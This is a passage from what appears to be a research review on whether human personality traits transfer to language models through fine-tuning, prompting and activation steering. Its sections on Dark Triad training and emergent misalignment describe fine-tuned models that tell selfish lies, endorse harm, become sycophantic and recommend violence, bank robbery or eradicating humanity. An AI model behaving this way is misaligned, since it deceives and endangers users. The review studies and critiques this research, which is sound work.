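The models trained on a single trait could have been choosing at random whether to tell selfish lies. Flipping a coin in each of the three rounds would produce 1.5 lies on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87. These models averaged between 1.43 and 1.62 lies, with standard deviations between 0.79 and 0.86, while the original models averaged 1.03. On the congruent dilemmas, the trained models endorsed harm 40% to 54% of the time, which is also near the 50% expected from coin flips.

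Random answering can't explain all of the results. Dark training raised the share of incongruent dilemmas in which the models endorsed harm from half to about 70%. Random answers would give every model a score of about 3 on the Short Dark Triad, but the Machiavellian models averaged 4.22 on Machiavellianism. However, the paper reports no test of general ability, so we can't tell how much of the lying reflects a trait rather than damage to the models' abilities.

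Training on "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" may also teach a preference for extreme answers. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found that this preference can arise even without questionnaires in the training data. They asked GPT-4o to answer a morality questionnaire in the role of 100 different people. Training on insecure code raised the share of answers at either end of the scale from 19% to 73%, while training on secure code raised it to 48%. Both kinds of training also made repeated answers to the same question less consistent, and insecure code had the larger effect.

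### Effect sizes and predictions

The effect sizes can't establish whether the match is real. The human analysis predicts traits from behavior and deliberately shrinks the coefficients, while the model experiment changes the trait and measures the effect on behavior. Lulla and colleagues compare the two sets of results in words but don't calculate how well they agree. Their significance tests for the models also treat repeated runs as separate cases, although there were only seven base models from three companies.

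One of their hypotheses was that affective dissonance would be the most central measure in a network of the human dark traits and empathy scales, as an earlier study had found. In their data, affective resonance was the most central, followed by psychopathy and then dissonance. Yet when they discuss the models, they say that dissonance was the most central measure in the network, and they count the models' low dissonance scores as a match. Dissonance was the strongest predictor of the overall Dark Triad score, which would have been a sounder basis for the comparison.

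For the models, the researchers predicted only that dark traits would generalize and shift moral reasoning in ways that mirror the human results. The paper doesn't mention preregistration or list in advance which training should affect which measure. The researchers also chose the model tests partly because those tests had predicted dark traits well in people, which is sensible but makes a broad match with the human results more likely.

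### Emergent misalignment

Models can become broadly antisocial without any personality trait in their training data. Betley and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

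In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that training on bad advice has the same effect. They generated 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers. When someone asked the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its ideas included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers to the same questions had no such effect.

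To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened each one while the model was writing. One of them, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

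Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains, from the text it first trains on. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give dangerous advice about brakes, so making the villain more active is an easy way to predict training data that contain such advice. But villains also lie, steal and threaten people, so the model becomes worse in areas the data didn't cover.

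Several studies support this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant part of a model's activations before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes it a more plausible cause than a pattern found only afterward. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes earlier findings that different narrow datasets change a model in nearly the same direction, perhaps because general badness is easier to learn than one specific fault.

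Researchers still disagree about what causes the effect. According to Domingues and colleagues, some attribute it to the intent that the training data imply, and others to properties of the training process. Costa and Vicente argue that bad training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. Models vary greatly in susceptibility. When Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets, Ministral-3 14B became much more misaligned, but Qwen3.8 27B hardly changed, possibly because their training method couldn't reach some parts of its unusual architecture.

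### Why specificity decides the question

Lulla and colleagues discuss emergent misalignment at length but did not run their tests on a model trained on bad car advice. Such a model would probably endorse more harm, tell more selfish lies and score higher on the Short Dark Triad, so its results would also "mirror" those of people with dark traits, even though nobody had trained it on a trait. Without this comparison, their results fit two explanations equally well: the models acquired particular personality traits, or training on questionnaires full of nasty answers is another way to bring out a generally villainous persona.

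Finding that different training produces different behavior isn't enough to rule out the villain explanation, because emergent misalignment has different forms too. Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on insecure code wrote more about control and violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice gave more harmful recommendations. Domingues and colleagues measured such differences across eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. To compare behaviors that start from different levels, they express each change as a share of the room left for it:

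$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b' - r_b}{1 - r_b}$$

Here $r_b$ is how often the original model shows behavior $b$, and $r_b'$ is how often the fine-tuned model does. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the fine-tuned model always shows the behavior.

Researchers found that a single misalignment rate measures the overall amount of change well but often doesn't show what form the change takes. Among pairs of models with identical rates on the standard eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. So a trait explanation has to predict which form the change takes, and predict it better than a model trained on code or car advice would.

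By the same formula, Machiavellian training in the Dark Triad models affected congruent and incongruent dilemmas about equally. The original models endorsed harm in 22.3% of the congruent dilemmas and 49.6% of the incongruent ones. Training raised these rates by 31.7 and 21.6 percentage points, which is 41% and 43% of the possible increase. In people, by contrast, Machiavellianism was linked almost entirely to the incongruent kind.

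Traits may also differ from emergent misalignment in how stable they are. Wang and colleagues almost completely reversed the effects of training on insecure code by training on 120 examples of secure code. Lulla and colleagues didn't test whether their models' dark traits would persist after a similar amount of harmless training.

The models may also differ internally. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to play a character barely changes what it internally represents as true. Emergent misalignment changes these representations much more, even on topics far from the training data. Running the same test on the Dark Triad models would indicate whether they more closely resemble role-playing models or emergently misaligned ones, at least for Llama, whose activations researchers can inspect.

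### Experiments with better controls

In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to disagree with 66 statements, such as "I insult people", that describe low conscientiousness, low agreeableness or low emotional stability (high neuroticism). During training, an algorithm altered the model's activations to push it toward agreeing, and the model learned to disagree anyway. Within 30 training steps, it almost stopped complying with harmful requests, although this training included none. However, a control in the paper substantially changes the interpretation of this result.

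Agreeable and conscientious people are less antisocial, and models fine-tuned on those traits complied less with harmful requests. But compliance could also fall to 5% or less when the training answers were reversed or shuffled, or when the statements were about unrelated traits such as artistic interests. Even a model that learned to agree that it insults people gave less help with harm, the opposite of what the link in humans predicts.

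When compliance had fallen to 5%, the original version scored at least 19% higher on a short knowledge test than the reversed and shuffled versions, which may have become safer largely because they had become less capable. The choice of trait therefore helped preserve ability, but a fall in harmful answers was not evidence of a particular trait.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that character has an effect of its own in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on answers to the same user questions from an evil character, a sycophantic one, or a "hallucinatory" one that confidently makes things up. Models trained on one topic, such as health, also expressed their character on others, such as careers. Training on evil answers caused much more misalignment than training on incorrect advice, which caused almost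 none in these two models. Incorrect advice lowered scores on a general knowledge test, while evil answers barely changed them.

However, the evil training answers already contained the kind of behavior that the tests measured. The experiment shows that a way of behaving can spread from one topic to another. To test for a link between a trait and a different behavior, which is what personality psychologists study, researchers would need training data that express the trait without showing the behavior.

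### The Big Five and reasoning

Fine-tuning on ordinary personality traits also affects models. In an early example, *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset of 100,000 dialogues based on how people express the Big Five in their writing. Models trained on it matched their target profiles better than prompted models did on two personality questionnaires. The correlations between their traits were also closer to those in people. This is a form of profile agreement, though it concerns links between traits rather than links between traits and behavior.

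Models trained for high conscientiousness, high agreeableness, low extraversion or low neuroticism also did better on reasoning tasks. Li and colleagues say this agrees with psychological findings about how these traits affect thinking. The agreement is partial at best, because openness, the Big Five trait most consistently linked to intelligence in people, isn't among them.

The link between a trait and behavior may also have a different cause in models than in people. A conscientious person might do well on a test because they study and check their work. A model trained on conscientious dialogue may just write out its steps more carefully, which tends to help language models whatever their personality. Comparing the models on answers of the same length and format would help separate the effect of the trait from the effect of writing out steps.

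### Warmth and sycophancy

The human findings seem to fail most clearly for warmth. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim et al., 2025) rewrote chatbot answers to sound warmer and trained models on them. The rewriting instructions asked for caring language and validation of the user's feelings, while keeping all the facts the same. According to *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026), the models became less accurate, and their sycophancy, or tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong, rose by 11 percentage points.

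Cheung and Yang found that warmth can also make models less safe. In three of four models, training on a dataset of empathetic conversations raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded, for example from 40% to 75% in Qwen2.5 7B. Agreeable people tend to be less antisocial, so the human link appears to be reversed in these three models.

But the two behaviors aren't equivalent. Agreeable people tend to give way in a conflict, which prevents harm if they might otherwise have started a fight. A chatbot, however, causes harm mostly by giving way to what a user asks. The fair human comparison would be whether agreeable people are more willing to go along with someone else's bad plan, which the meta-analyses on aggression don't cover. Sycophancy could therefore be a transfer of one part of agreeableness, even though it looks as if the trait as a whole failed to transfer.

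The link between warmth and compliance also depends on the training data. Cheung and Yang rewrote conversations so that the user was disagreeable and the assistant responded warmly and calmed things down. Despite the paper's title, the low agreeableness was in the user's messages, not in the model. All four models trained on these conversations became warmer and helped with fewer harmful requests. When only the user's messages were rewritten, the models were mostly safer than after ordinary warmth training, but no warmer than the original models.

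## Traits given by prompt: questionnaire answers compared with behavior in tasks

Two studies that gave models traits by prompt seem to contradict each other. Yehudai and colleagues prompted models with values and found that the values were associated with much the same behavior as in people. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that models' descriptions of their own personality hardly predicted their behavior in tasks, and that assigning a personality changed the descriptions far more than the behavior.

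### Value prompts and human correlations

Yehudai and colleagues tested seven models, including versions of Meta's Llama-3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Each prompt described a person who greatly values one of the ten basic values. The models then answered a values questionnaire and five questionnaires about behavior or personality under each prompt.

Up to 53% of real people have no single dominant value, so ten simulated people with one extreme value each would not represent a human population well. The researchers used the model without a value prompt to represent people with no dominant value, and weighted the ten prompted versions by how often each value dominates in human samples. They then correlated every value with every behavior across the simulated population and compared the results with published human correlations. In the table, 1 means the model and human patterns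 are the same and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Questionnaire | Human data | Average agreement | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity game | 46 Israeli business students | 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| Everyday behavior (85 acts) | Adults and students in four countries | 0.73 | 0.60 to 0.79 |
| Big Five | 246 Israeli psychology students | 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.71 |
| Donations to nine kinds of cause | 1,318 Australian and American donors | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.50 |
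| Prosocial behavior (16 statements) | 585 young Italians | 0.39 | −0.04 to 0.60 |

One small model, Llama-3 8B, accounts for much of the low average on prosocial behavior. Without it, the average is 0.46.

The models answered the values questionnaire and the behavior questionnaires separately, with only the prompt in common, so any correlation between the two sets of answers has to come from differences between the prompts. The charity game comes closest to a test of behavior. A player either keeps 15 shekels or gives them to a partner, in which case another 15 go to charity. But a model can't spend the money, so its choice is in effect a statement about what the imagined person would do.

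The prompts' wording also overlaps with the questionnaires. The universalism prompt mentions protecting the environment, and environmental organizations are one of the nine causes. The everyday behavior questionnaire lists acts that psychologists chose because they express particular values. A model could do fairly well on both by matching words.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced the description of the value with a values questionnaire that a value-prompted model had already filled in. In four of the seven models, the average agreement with people hardly changed. In GPT-OSS-120B, for example, it went from 0.66 to 0.68. In the other three, it fell from between 0.51 and 0.62 to below 0.20. So some models can work out from a list of ratings how someone with those ratings would behave, while others apparently need the description. The filled-in questionnaire also mentions things like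 caring for others, so the experiment reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it.

### What the similarity score leaves out

The agreement score is the measure of profile agreement from earlier, a correlation between the human correlations and the model's:

$$S_B = \rho\left(\operatorname{vec}(C^{(H)}),\ \operatorname{vec}(C^{(M)})\right)$$

Here $C^{(H)}$ is the table of human correlations, with a row for each value and a column for each behavior, and $C^{(M)}$ is the same table for the model. $\operatorname{vec}$ flattens a table into a list. For donations, there are ten values and nine kinds of cause, so each list has 90 numbers.

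Suppose three human correlations are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, and the model's are three times as large: 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9. Both lists average zero, so the score is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

$$S_B = \frac{0.12 + 0.03 + 0.27}{\sqrt{0.14 \times 1.26}} = \frac{0.42}{0.42} = 1$$

The score is perfect even though the third correlation corresponds to 9% of the variation in behavior in people and 81% in the model. A simple remedy is to also report the slope, the number that human correlations are multiplied by to get the model's. In this example, the slope is 0.42 divided by 0.14, or 3.

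The agreement measure ignores the size of the correlations, which probably explains why the makeup of the simulated population mattered so little. When Yehudai and colleagues dropped the unprompted models and gave all ten values equal weight, the values must have varied much more, which should have made the correlations larger. Yet the average agreement on each questionnaire changed by at most about 0.04.

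Suppose that, for a single behavior such as the choice in the charity game, the human correlations and the model's both follow a cosine wave around the value circle, with its ten values evenly spaced. The score then equals the cosine of the angle between the two peaks. A score of 0.78 means that the model's peak is 39° from the human one, slightly more than one value away. A wave with a randomly placed peak would score at least that high about 21% of the time. The average score for prosocial behavior, 0.39, corresponds to a peak 67° away, and a random wave would score at least that high 37% of the time.

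These scores are much weaker evidence than they look. The researchers mark nearly all of them as significant at the 1% level, but their test resamples the models' answers and checks whether the average score differs from zero. It doesn't account for the noise in the human data or the small number of values. If the ten values were independent, a score for one behavior would have to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Most models' scores for the charity game exceed 0.63, but none of their scores for prosocial behavior do.

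The human data for the charity game are especially noisy. With 46 students, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.15. If the true correlations had a standard deviation of 0.2 across the values, even a model that reproduced them exactly would typically score only about 0.80 against the measured ones. Four models scored 0.85 or more, so either the true correlations vary more than that or chance errors in the human data raised the models' scores.

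### Self-descriptions and five tasks

Han and colleagues gave questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation (control over one's impulses and progress toward goals) to 12 models that developers had trained to follow instructions. They ran each model 27 times, combining three neutral system prompts, three temperatures (a setting for how random the output is) and three repetitions. Then they gave the same models tasks with five outcomes:

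- In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that a bad card would cost points and end the game.
- To measure stereotyping, the researchers had it assign words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups.
- It answered factual questions and rated its confidence, which showed how overconfident it was.
- It then rated its confidence in the same answers again, which showed how consistent it was.
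- To measure sycophancy, they asked for a yes-or-no verdict on a moral dilemma, then repeated the question with a user arguing for the opposite verdict.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Of the significant links, 52% had the direction that the researchers expected from human studies, compared with 50% expected by chance. So the questionnaire answers seemed to be related to behavior, but the direction of the links matched human studies about as often as it would by chance.

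Larger models matched the direction expected from human studies more often than smaller ones. Those studies gave a clear direction for 28 links. Counting links whether or not they were significant, the smaller Llama and Qwen models matched 43% to 50%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, GPT-4o 68%, and Qwen3-235B 82% (23 links). Only Qwen3-235B did significantly better than chance. With 12 models, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one would pass that test by luck, though 23 of 28 is a high score even for the best of 12.

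### Small variation and strong prompts

The traits could vary very little under the neutral prompts. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, had six models fill in a values questionnaire 300 times per prompt and compared the answers with those of 53,472 people. The correlations between values resembled human ones when the researchers added an instruction to answer as a person who cares about something specific, such as obeying all rules and laws, but not when the instructions were plain. Repeated runs of one model are therefore a poor substitute for a sample of different people.

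A narrow range also shrinks correlations. If a trait varies only a quarter as widely between runs of a model as between people, a correlation of 0.30 becomes about 0.08. A researcher would need roughly 1,200 independent runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. With 27 runs, a simple correlation has to exceed 0.38 to be significant. So the study could easily have missed links within a single model that were as strong as the human ones.

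Comparing runs of GPT-4o shows whether GPT-4o is more sycophantic under the settings that make it describe itself as more agreeable, whereas human studies mostly compare agreeable people with other people. The two links can even have opposite signs, as with coffee and neuroticism.

### The agreeable persona

Han and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids the problem of small variation. They used three styles of prompt from earlier research to tell the same 12 models to be "agreeable, supportive, compassionate", or something similar, and compared the results with those from the neutral prompts.

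The researchers measured how well a model's answers predicted whether the persona was present. In one analysis, a self-reported agreeableness score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 (logistic regression coefficient 3.95), while one standard deviation more sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03 (coefficient 0.03). Across the three prompt styles, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and the highest was significant. A persona built around discipline and focus likewise raised self-reported self-regulation but had no detectable effect in the card game.

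These coefficients measure how detectable a persona is rather than how many answers it changed, but the contrast is too large for that to explain. Differences between the models are a likelier complication. Without personas, the six large models were significantly more sycophantic when they described themselves as more agreeable, while the six small models were significantly less sycophantic when they did so. If the persona also had opposite effects in different models, the average would hide them.

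The wording of the prompts explains part of the difference from the value results. Someone told to imagine valuing power over people and resources can easily guess whether to keep 15 shekels. But a prompt to be supportive and compassionate doesn't indicate whether a model should change its mind about a moral dilemma, because a compassionate person might well stick to the verdict that spares someone harm. Similarly, a disciplined, goal-oriented player of the card game could turn over few cards to avoid a loss or many to maximize points.

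### How solid the human expectations were

Yehudai and colleagues compared their models with correlations that psychologists had measured using the same or similar questionnaires. Han and colleagues had to infer most of their expectations from studies of other behavior. For sycophancy, they drew partly on research on how applicants flatter interviewers. They also cited a study for the claim that agreeable people are more sycophantic, but its title describes a link between agreeableness and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think.

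The closest human counterpart to the sycophancy task is Solomon Asch's experiment, in which participants judge the length of lines after hearing other people give a wrong answer. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated it with 210 participants, each in a group with five confederates. Participants gave the group's wrong answer about 33% of the time on line lengths and conformed about 38% of the time on political questions. Apart from openness, no personality trait had a convincing link with conformity. If that is right, the agreeable persona's weak effect on sycophancy matches the human result.

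The evidence on people is mixed, though. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes a study of women in which conformity was associated with stability, a broad factor that combines high agreeableness, high conscientiousness and low neuroticism. This supports Han and colleagues' expectation for agreeableness but goes against their expectation that neurotic models would be more sycophantic. Across all 12 models, neuroticism was associated with less sycophancy, which they counted as a mismatch with people. Openness was also associated with less sycophancy, as they had expected.

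The score of 52% therefore reflects links that have the wrong direction in the models, and it may also reflect links whose expected direction was wrong to begin with. Wrong expectations would pull even a perfectly humanlike model's score toward 50%.

### Asking about the behavior itself

Much of the same team studied the problem again in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They point out that Big Five traits predict specific behavior poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. People's intentions predict their behavior better, with a correlation of about 0.47. According to the theory of planned behavior, people form an intention based on their attitude to an act, what they think others expect, and how much control they feel they have.

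The researchers tested 11 models on a card game, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. They wrote questions about the exact behavior in each task. For the card game, they asked whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully, rather than whether it is cautious. In some runs, the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation. In others, the model could not see its earlier answers when it started the task.

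| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Answers to Big Five questionnaires predicted behavior far less well. Even when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the best correlations on the first three tasks were only 0.06 to 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three showed a significant correlation, and only one of those was in the expected direction.

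The collapse for sycophancy is the most informative result. Self-reports were fairly consistent between the two kinds of run, with a correlation of 0.59, but sycophantic behavior was not (−0.02). When the questionnaire was in the same conversation as the task, it seems to have worked rather like a prompt and changed the behavior it was supposed to predict. It came in two versions, one about judging independently and one about deferring to others when uncertain, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it.

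Qwen3-235B was the most humanlike model in the earlier study. Across the tasks, its answers about intentions correlated with its behavior at 0.72 within the same conversation but at −0.14 across separate conversations. Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations.

The researchers describe the average correlation as human-level when the questionnaire and tasks share a conversation, but they base this on an average of 0.40 that excludes the implicit bias task. With that task included, the average is 0.25. They argue that theory predicts a negative correlation for implicit bias, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But they also report that people's stated biases and their results on such tests usually correlate at about 0.15 to 0.25, so a correlation of −0.59 has the opposite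 sign from the typical human finding. Separate conversations are also the fairer comparison, because people don't usually have their questionnaire answers in front of them when they act.

Self-reports and behavior still differed when the researchers gave each model 30 personas that varied in background, occupation and personality. The personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But the correlation between self-reports and sycophancy in separate conversations rose only to 0.09, and the correlation with honesty fell to 0.38.

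Psychologists designed both kinds of questionnaire for people, which could explain why models' answers don't match their behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested this explanation with 300 new statements about things language models do, such as agreeing too readily, refusing harmless requests and adding details nobody asked for. Each of 25 models rated every statement 30 times. Except on verbosity, self-reports still didn't track behavior, whether people, other models or automatic measures assessed it. Models may report their verbosity accurately because users and developers so often complain about it, but verbosity is also much easier to measure than sycophancy.

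The gap between self-reports and behavior is another reason not to rely on a questionnaire to check whether conditioning worked. Steering is a more direct way to try to change both together.

### When prompted traits have larger effects than human ones

A prompt can also change behavior too much. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play a game that 764 people had played before. The player chooses one of nine locations that lead toward a predator. Location 1 gives 1 point, location 2 gives 4, and so on up to 81, but the risk of attack rises too, and a player who is attacked loses 10 points. The player knows the rewards but has to learn the risks, playing 120 rounds alone and then 60 with a partner.

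Without a personality prompt, the model's choices varied too little between agents (separate runs of the model). The standard deviation of the agents' average locations was 0.70, compared with 1.36 for people. The researchers therefore tried three kinds of prompt to create cautious and bold agents, with five levels of each. They estimated each agent's attitude to risk as a number $\theta$, which is below 1 for agents that avoid risk and above 1 for agents that seek it.

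| Kind of prompt | Range of average $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| Big Five statements | 0.07 to 0.92 |
| Direct label, such as "a moderately risk-tolerant person" | 0.00 to 1.35 |
| Attitude and intention toward risk | 0.00 to 1.34 |

Broad personality statements changed behavior here, even though the agents had to learn the risks from experience. The statements also changed how agents learned, but they never made the average agent seek risk. Okada and colleagues chose the prompts about attitudes and intentions, citing Kocielnik's team. Their comparison suggests that describing an intention wasn't necessary, because labeling an agent as risk-tolerant worked just as well. The Big Five may do worse mainly because none of the five traits is about risk.

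The main experiment kept three prompts, labeled averse, neutral and risky. When playing alone, agents given these prompts chose average locations of 3.11, 4.45 and 7.18, respectively. The averse and risky agents were about three human standard deviations apart, although the risky prompt only describes someone who generally finds risks worthwhile and leans toward the bolder option.

Within each group, the published standard deviation of agents' average locations was between 0.52 and 0.88. Together with the differences between the group averages, these figures imply that the prompt explains about 88% of the variation in location, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.94. In humans, a correlation of 0.20 between a trait and a behavior explains 4% of the variation, and the correlation of 0.47 for intentions explains 22%.

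The prompts caused unusually large differences in behavior, and agents with the same prompt differed unusually little because they are all copies of one model. Either effect alone would raise the correlation. The researchers also picked prompts that produced clearly separate groups, which exaggerates the correlation further. The correlation would be lower in a population with many unprompted agents and a few prompted to be bold or cautious.

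A prompt can even make agents act the same way regardless of circumstances. One of the cautious prompts describes someone who generally thinks taking risks is unwise and leans toward the safer option. All 50 agents with this prompt chose location 1 in every round, so they never learned anything about the predators. Many cautious people would presumably try location 2 at some point.

The labels are also misleading. The prompt for the averse agents describes someone who prefers the highest average payoff and weighs gains and losses evenly, which is the usual definition of indifference to risk. That prompt should have produced a $\theta$ near 1, but the average was 0.33. The researchers named the group after its behavior. This works for creating cautious agents, but anyone studying transfer has to define the trait before looking at the behavior.

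In the rounds with a partner, people and agents both moved toward their partner's preferred level of risk, but through different processes. People moved more when they were further from their partner, and they responded to their partner's last move. The agents responded only weakly to distance and not detectably to the partner's moves. People who gave more weight to their partner's preferences were also less biased in their own favor when sharing out credit and blame ($r = -0.25$). This link between behavior and judgment was weaker for the agents ($r = -0.15$) and was no longer significant after accounting for the distance between partners.

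### Personality scores in a cooperation game

*How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) used traits that varied more naturally than those in extreme prompts, which arguably make exaggeration inevitable. The researchers placed 100 agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a two-dimensional surface where they could move and play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Every agent's prompt listed five personality scores between 0 and 1, drawn at random around 0.5, which the prompt described as average for a human.

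When agents could remember their last encounter with each neighbor, agreeableness correlated with cooperation (0.55) and extraversion with distance moved (0.58). In an earlier experiment with people, agreeable participants also formed clusters and moved less, and extraverted ones moved more. The results for neuroticism didn't match, because neurotic people often switched between cooperating and defecting, whereas neurotic agents switched slightly less than other agents and cooperated less.

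Hishiki and colleagues report only the direction of the human results, so we can't compare the sizes directly. Both of the stronger correlations are well above 0.20, which correlations between human traits and behavior rarely exceed, even though most agents had scores in the middle of the scale. But unlike people in an experiment, the agents saw their personality scores before every move. The prompt also asked them to explain each decision in terms of their personality and past interactions, which encourages them to act on the scores.

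Giving agents personality scores greatly reduced cooperation. With a memory of one encounter, agents cooperated 26% of the time with the scores and 83% without them. With a memory of three, the figures were 8% and 51%. The scores were average overall, so they should not have made the population unusually selfish. The researchers suggest that a few disagreeable or neurotic agents defect first and the others learn to distrust everyone.

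Alternatively, any human personality profile may make Gemini act less like a cooperative assistant. Giving all 100 agents a score of 0.5 on every trait would separate the two explanations. If cooperation stayed near 83%, the differences between agents would explain the drop. If it still fell to around 26%, much of the apparent effect of personality would come from telling the model that it has one.

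## Traits changed by steering a model's internal activations

When a prompt describes an agent as agreeable, the model can write whatever fits the description. Steering uses no such description, and researchers can make the same change to the model's activations while it fills in a questionnaire, gives advice or plays a game. If all three behaviors shift as expected for that trait, that is evidence that one internal cause drives them.

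### Finding and adding a direction

A trait direction is the average difference in activations between text that shows a lot of the trait and text that shows little. Comparing pairs of responses to the same situation makes the direction cleaner, because most of what has nothing to do with the trait cancels out:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{\text{high}} - a_i^{\text{low}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, and $a_i^{\text{high}}$ and $a_i^{\text{low}}$ are the average activations over the words of the two responses in pair $i$, at one layer (one of the successive stages of the model's computation). The result, $v$, is a list of a few thousand numbers, often called a persona vector. Steering adds it back while the model is writing:

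$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

$h$ and $h'$ are the model's activations at that layer before and after the change, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model toward the trait, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it away.

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) made a vector for altruism in the model Qwen 2.5-7B from responses to 50 moral dilemmas. The model then played the dictator game, in which one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and $55 at a steering strength of $\alpha = 3$. Its stated reasons also changed, with the word "utility" appearing 1.5 times per response at $\alpha = -3$ but almost never at $\alpha = 3$.

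Steering away from altruism worked less well. Below $\alpha = -2$, the model became more generous again in the dictator game, and strong steering in either direction made its answers less coherent. The model may therefore not represent selfishness as simply the opposite of altruism.

### Features for the Big Five

An average difference can include anything that separates the two sets of responses, such as a habit of wording. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) instead used a sparse autoencoder to search for a single feature for each Big Five trait in an 8-billion-weight Llama model trained by DeepSeek. Other researchers used the same tool to find the "toxic persona" feature behind emergent misalignment.

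For each trait, a larger model wrote 500 pairs of responses. In a pair about a karaoke night, the extravert picks upbeat songs and gets others to join in, while the introvert mostly watches. The researchers kept features that were active in at least 80 more responses of one kind than of the other. Then they steered with each one:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\phi_i\,W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}$$

$W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $\phi_i$ is the highest activation the feature reached during the autoencoder's training. Multiplying by $\phi_i$ keeps the change within a range the model produces on its own.

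Most features that distinguished the two kinds of response did not steer the model. Psychologists reviewed 723 candidates and found that only 138 changed the model's answers coherently and in line with the trait. One rejected feature was active in 88% of the conscientious responses and 10% of the others, but adding it hardly changed what the model wrote.

The table shows the five features the researchers selected. The last column gives the share of high-trait choices on TRAIT, a test in which the model reads about a user's situation and picks a piece of advice.

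| Trait | Active in high / low responses (of 500 each) | Same, after paraphrasing | High-trait advice: steered down / unsteered / steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 202 / 45 | 224 / 64 | 63% / 71% / 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 347 / 31 | 349 / 20 | 83% / 87% / 90% |
| Extraversion | 429 / 110 | 446 / 148 | 40% / 45% / 66% |
| Neuroticism | 322 / 48 | 252 / 101 | 10% / 21% / 44% |
| Openness | 234 / 102 | 208 / 113 | 52% / 52% / 54% |

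The paraphrase check tests whether a feature responds to meaning or to particular words. All five features still passed the 80-response threshold, but the gap for neuroticism fell from 274 to 151, so this feature probably depends partly on wording. The conscientiousness feature is active almost entirely on full stops. Low-trait responses have full stops too, so the feature must respond to more than punctuation. Zhang and colleagues think it reflects the meaning of the clause before the full stop, which is plausible but makes it hard to say which part of the meaning matters.

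Steering shifted the advice in the intended direction for every trait, though hardly at all for openness. At least 94% of the answers remained usable. An average-difference vector had a larger effect on agreeableness (from 42% to 81%), but with the one for neuroticism, at most 28% of answers were usable. In one case, the model said more than 20 times that it felt stuck.

### Gains and losses on social tasks

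The researchers then used the same five features on SocialEval, a test of interpersonal abilities. These are some of the scores:

| Trait | Ability | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Anger management | 29% | 52% | 52% |
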